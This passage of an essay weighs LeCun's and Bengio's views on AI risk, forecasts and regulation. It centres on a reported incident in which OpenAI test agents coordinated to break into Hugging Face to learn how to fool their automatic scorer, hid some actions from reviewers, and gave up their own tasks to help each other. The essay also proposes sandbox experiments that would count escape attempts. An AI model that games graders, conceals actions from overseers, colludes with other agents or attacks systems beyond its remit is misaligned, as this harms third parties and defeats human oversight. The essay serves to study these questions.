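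An outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, produced the finding that is hardest to reconcile with LeCun's reading. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and that 700 of them worked together to attack Hugging Face. Most did so to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Some volunteered, without being asked, for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others.

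A commenter on Cotra's essay offered the simpler explanation that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating or hiding information helped them do so. That explains most of what they did, but not why an agent would give up its own task to help others. Perhaps the agents had come to treat the group's success as their task, or were imitating the teamwork in the human writing they had learned from. Either way, they had acquired an aim that was not in their instructions.

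There is less evidence that the agents were working against people. OpenAI found few signs that they tried to thwart human reviewers in addition to the automatic graders. Cotra agrees that the agents were targeting the graders, but she reports that they disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts she and her colleagues studied, and that the same tricks could have misled a human reader.

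Whether this was a loss of control depends on how long the loss must last. People eventually regained control when Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and OpenAI stopped the test and locked away the models. But OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. For at least a week, OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking, or had attacked, another company.

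A further experiment could help decide between the readings. OpenAI could put the same models in a secure sandbox, give them tasks they can solve, tell them clearly to stay inside, and count all their attempts to leave, including failed ones. LeCun's reading implies that the attempts would nearly disappear with proper instructions. If agents still tried to escape, or still sacrificed their own tasks for other agents, Bengio's reading would be much more convincing. OpenAI's repeat of the test was a partial version of this experiment, but it changed both the instructions and the surrounding software, so it cannot show which mattered.

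### What the break-in implies for policy

OpenAI had not published the models that attacked Hugging Face, so the incident is not evidence that open weights cause harm. It even provides an argument for them, since Hugging Face was already using its own open models to reconstruct the attack when OpenAI got in touch. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that every defender needs broad access to AI, which is close to what LeCun has said for years.

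But the incident also gives some support to Bengio's worry about capable open models, although no open model misbehaved in it. The hundredfold improvement came from instructions and software that OpenAI puts around a model, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave those out. OpenAI had also weakened the models' tendency to refuse dangerous requests, which people can do to an open model by retraining it. OpenAI expects criminals to use groups of agents like these before long.

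LeCun's own diagnosis of bad engineering also supports regulation, because a government could require better engineering, as it does for aircraft. In a letter in October, Bengio and more than 400 other scientists asked for standard ways to contain AI systems during testing, and LeCun could support that without believing in an AI takeover. Supporting it would be awkward for him, though, because he distinguishes research from products and does not want governments to regulate research. The harm to Hugging Face came from research, as OpenAI never intended to release the more powerful of the models involved.

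Neither man changed his general position because of the incident. Bengio had expected something like it, and LeCun already thought that the companies were careless and their agents badly designed, so it could do little to settle their disagreement.

### LeCun's forecasts about language models

Some of LeCun's forecasts are easier to check. In January 2022 he told Lex Fridman that a language model, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes down anything so obvious. Within about 15 months, models trained mostly on text were answering such questions correctly. Text evidently contains more information about the physical world than LeCun had assumed, although answering questions about that world doesn't give a model the ability to act in it.

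In a talk in New York in March 2023, he gave a mathematical reason for thinking that language models could not become reliable. They write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, that the errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

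*P*(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*.

If *e* is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about 37% of the time and one of 10,000 tokens almost never.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a severe test of this argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and announced it on 20 November. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an unrepaired error, the formula would put the chance that the proof is valid at about one in 24 million. On 21 November, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had accepted every step.

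LeCun's arithmetic was correct, but his assumption about errors does not hold for this kind of work. Lean rejects a faulty step, so the mathematician or the model can try again. Models that reason at length before answering also find some of their own mistakes.

LeCun now makes exceptions for mathematics and software development, where computers can check much of the work. In Seoul on 12 October, according to 박, he said that today's AI otherwise only reproduces knowledge that people have accumulated. AI's results in mathematics had become hard to dismiss by then, since in September OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. LeCun could defend a narrower version of his view, in which language models do well where they can test their answers quickly and easily, and badly in the physical world, where a failed attempt may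 injure someone.

LeCun was not much impressed by the Riemann proof. Imperatrice (2026) reports in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »* that Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took it as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. LeCun joked that an AI that still couldn't drive was a funny sort of superintelligence. His complaint is about general models, so the driverless taxis that carry passengers in several cities don't answer it, because they rely on systems built for driving. He was already using driving as his example in 2022, so he didn't invent this standard to avoid admitting defeat.

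Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, points out that Alpöge guided the work over months, and argues that current AI could not have done it alone. This is a reason to doubt that AI can already replace mathematicians. It is less relevant to misuse, since a criminal using a model would also be guiding it.

LeCun's main forecast, made at Davos in January 2025, was that within five years nobody in their right mind would use language models of the kind then in use as the central component of an AI system. It has until January 2030 to come true. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still calling these models a dead end in July 2026. The leading companies were still building on them at that time.

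LeCun has moved somewhat closer to Bengio on when human-level AI will arrive. In March 2024 he told Fridman that it would take at least a decade and probably much more. That October he wrote that it would take several years, if not a decade. He presented this as consistent with what he had always thought, but it allows for a much earlier date than his March forecast.

These revisions have not changed the policies LeCun supports. On the day he made an exception for software, he also rejected calls for a slowdown. Yet software is where dangerous capabilities have advanced furthest, because a model that is good at writing programs is usually good at finding their weaknesses. LeCun responded in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, a safeguard he had called inferior in Paris.

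This is some evidence against the idea that beliefs about AI's abilities determine his policy views. It would be stronger if he had said that his opposition to regulation depended on language models being bad at software. He may instead be relying on two beliefs he hasn't revised: that no sudden takeover is possible and that defenders will keep up.

### Bengio's forecasts and his new optimism

Bengio's forecasts have been more accurate than LeCun's so far, although the most important one is not yet due. In a 2023 FAQ, Bengio gave a range of 5 to 20 years for superhuman AI, or about 2028 to 2043. He also wrote that developers might get there by training existing generative models to reason. OpenAI released o1, the first well-known model of this kind, in September 2024.

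In his open letter of October 2026, Bengio wrote that researchers had predicted, years or even decades ago, most of the harms now appearing. This is fair for the Hugging Face agents, since ten years before the incident OpenAI itself published work on models that cheat for rewards. But correctly predicting that AI will cheat does not show that it will cause a catastrophe. If Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20% chance was right, there will most likely be no catastrophe, and a decade without one would not prove him wrong.

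His optimism is harder to interpret. *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he had felt "desperate" three years earlier, when he had no idea how anyone could solve the problem. By January 2026 he was "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals. Yet that September he still asked the Security Council for licences, and in November he sounded as alarmed as ever when quoted in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. If beliefs about control explain his policy views, one might expect such a large gain in confidence to have softened them.

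But he had become more confident that a safe method was possible. That doesn't mean he expected companies to use it. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that researchers were still building the Scientist AI. In January he had hoped to finish it "in a reasonable number of years", before the companies' systems became powerful enough to cause terrible problems.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let *w* be the probability that the method works, and *u* the probability that every frontier developer adopts it in time. If the risk of catastrophe would otherwise be 20%, and the method removes all of it when it works and everyone uses it, the remaining risk is

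20% × (1 − *w* × *u*).

The table uses invented values. The chance that everyone adopts the method is set at 20% without regulation and 80% with a law requiring it.

| Probability that the method works | Risk without the law | Risk with the law | Reduction due to the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 18.2% | 12.8% | 5.4 points |
| 90% | 16.4% | 5.6% | 10.8 points |

When Bengio's confidence in the method doubles, the risk without a law falls by less than two points, but the benefit of the law doubles because it now makes companies adopt a method that probably works. He could therefore become much more hopeful about controlling AI and also want regulation more, without any change in his values.

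His optimism does not count against the technical explanation while the method remains unused. That explanation would be weaker if every frontier developer had adopted a proven method and he still demanded approval before training on the grounds that AI might escape control. Even then, he might want oversight because of worries about power, which no guardrail removes. He told Goldman that a safe method could still be dangerous "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and that his laboratory's board would have to consider how to keep its work from becoming "a tool of domination".

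The calculation also fits the least flattering explanation, since LawZero would gain from such a law too.

### What they have said would change their minds

According to Owen, in *AI's existential risks*, Bengio said in autumn 2024 that he and LeCun agreed that AI could pose an existential risk, but disagreed about how soon it might do so and whether industry could contain it. If that is right, the events of 2026 should have brought LeCun closer to Bengio, because AI improved at mathematics and software faster than LeCun's arguments had suggested, and OpenAI failed to contain its agents. LeCun readily accepts that OpenAI failed, but he thinks competent engineers could have contained the agents, so he draws no conclusion about industry in general.

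LeCun has rarely said what evidence would change his mind, but he has come closest in two remarks. He has said that debating existential risk is premature until somebody has a system that can learn as well as a cat, and he told the BBC in June 2023 that "if you realise it's not safe you just don't build it".

The cat is a strange threshold for LeCun to choose, because his company, AMI Labs, is trying to build systems that learn about the world as animals do. If it succeeds, it will meet his condition for taking the debate seriously.

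In his remark to the BBC, he assumed that developers would discover a danger in time and that all of them would then stop. The staff who saw the warning in June 2026 let the test continue. With open weights, thousands of people may have copied a model before anyone discovers a danger.

Bengio has been more explicit about what would change his mind. He opens his 2023 FAQ by wishing to be convinced "that we need not worry". The limits on access he proposed there would end once a system was demonstrably safe. He would then welcome a large and diverse set of such systems as a defence against rogue ones, which is nearly LeCun's position. He also said that people would have a chance to adapt if AI's intelligence grew slowly enough. These conditions seem sincere, but he did not say what would demonstrate safety or how slow the growth would need to be.

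Their published estimates, though not of quite the same event, roughly show how much evidence it would take to move each man to 1%. Bengio, starting at 20%, would need evidence about 25 times as likely if AI is safe as if it is heading for catastrophe. LeCun, starting at 0.01%, would need evidence about 100 times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it is safe; two independent findings, each ten times as likely, would be enough.

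### Observations that would test the four explanations

The next table lists six observations that might change one man's position. All the entries are inferences from the four explanations and from what the two men have said about related questions, and neither man has promised to respond in any of these ways.

| Observation | If technical beliefs decide | If risk tolerance decides | If views of power decide | If institutional interests decide |
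|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents pursue unrequested goals inside sound containment | LeCun accepts limits on training such agents | LeCun accepts limits only if the risk now exceeds his threshold | LeCun wants public scrutiny of closed laboratories and still defends open release | LeCun blames language models and recommends AMI Labs' design |
| Guardrails fail in a world-model planner | LeCun says his design is not yet safe and accepts outside checks | LeCun continues if he finds the remaining risk acceptable | LeCun publishes the failure so that everyone can study it | LeCun plays down the failure or delays publishing it |
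| Investigators trace mass deaths to open weights | LeCun accepts limits on similar models | LeCun accepts limits if the lives saved outweigh the benefits lost | LeCun accepts limits only if they do not create gatekeepers | LeCun opposes limits that would hurt AMI Labs |
| A control method works at frontier scale | Bengio drops approval before training for systems that use it | Bengio relaxes only when the remaining risk is below about 1% | Bengio still wants public control of who uses AI and for what | Bengio welcomes the method if LawZero made it and doubts it if a rival did |
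| Capable open models circulate for years without severe misuse | Bengio supports releasing models of similar ability | Bengio waits for a much longer record | Bengio still wants a public body to approve each release | Bengio continues to warn of catastrophe |
| Research proves that oversight entrenches large firms | Bengio keeps licences, because AI is no safer than before | Bengio compares the danger of a monopoly with that of a catastrophe | Bengio redesigns the licences or prefers public laboratories | Bengio keeps any rule that creates demand for LawZero's guardrails |

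The most useful test for LeCun is a failure of his own guardrails. If he promptly announced that a planner built by AMI Labs had bypassed its rules, he would be speaking against the interests of his company and its investors, which would be good evidence that his technical beliefs are sincere and responsive to facts. If he also accepted that later versions needed outside approval, his beliefs about control would evidently influence his policy views too. Silence would be harder to interpret, because outsiders might not know that anything had failed.

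LeCun's response to misbehaviour by language-model agents, even in a perfect sandbox, would reveal little about his motives. Honest doubts about language models and a commercial interest in replacing them would both lead him to say that companies should build something else. His position on rules would reveal more. If he proposed mandatory limits on such agents that also applied to AMI Labs, self-interest would be a less likely explanation.

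Bengio's response to a competitor's success would help show what motivates him. Suppose AMI Labs built a frontier-scale planner, and independent laboratories spent a year trying and failing to defeat its guardrails. If his concern is control, he should accept that result as readily as a success by LawZero. If he held AMI Labs to a higher standard without pointing to a real difference in the evidence, institutional interests would look more important.

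Bengio's response to proof that licences entrench large firms would show whether he cares more about control of AI or about concentrated power. The proof would have to come from the AI industry, because privacy law is only an analogy. Economists could compare how many new developers reach the frontier in countries with and without licensing, although there may be too few frontier developers to show much. Since the finding would not make AI any safer, someone who cared only about control would keep the licences, while someone who cared mainly about concentrated power would look for another way to supervise the companies.

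An attack that killed many people would probably change more minds than anything else in the table, but it would reveal little about why the two men disagree, because almost anyone would accept some new restriction after it. Investigators would also have to show that the attackers could not have carried it out with a search engine or a closed model, since LeCun denies that language models add much to what is already available. A smaller attack would reveal more about the reasons for their disagreement, because people with different values could still react to it differently.

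Years without severe misuse would be surprisingly weak evidence. If a disaster has a constant probability *q* each year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is

(1 − *q*)^*n*.

If five years passed without incident, a yearly risk of 45% would still be just barely plausible at the usual 5% standard. Ruling out a yearly risk of 1% by the same standard would take almost 300 such years. The models would also keep changing, so a good record for one generation would not show that the next was safe. Bengio could therefore reasonably remain worried after five years, and an observer could not tell whether he was being cautious, stubborn or loyal to his donors.

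Disasters are rare, so researchers can learn faster by counting failed attacks in which people used open models, or by measuring how much those models help novices with dangerous tasks. If technical beliefs explain the two men's disagreement, figures that stay near zero as the models improve should make Bengio more willing to see them released, and figures that rise steadily should make LeCun less willing.

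Such tests would be more convincing if both men wrote down beforehand how they would respond to the results. Bengio could say which tests a model must pass before he would support publishing its weights, and LeCun could say how much measured harm would lead him to accept limits. Otherwise, either can explain an unwelcome result after the fact, as LeCun did with the sandboxes and as Bengio could do if many years passed without serious harm from AI.

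Bengio's interval for the arrival of superhuman AI begins in 2028. LeCun predicted that language models would lose their central place in the leading systems by January 2030. If they haven't, he will have been wrong about the belief on which he founded his company, and he will have to decide whether he was wrong about regulation too.
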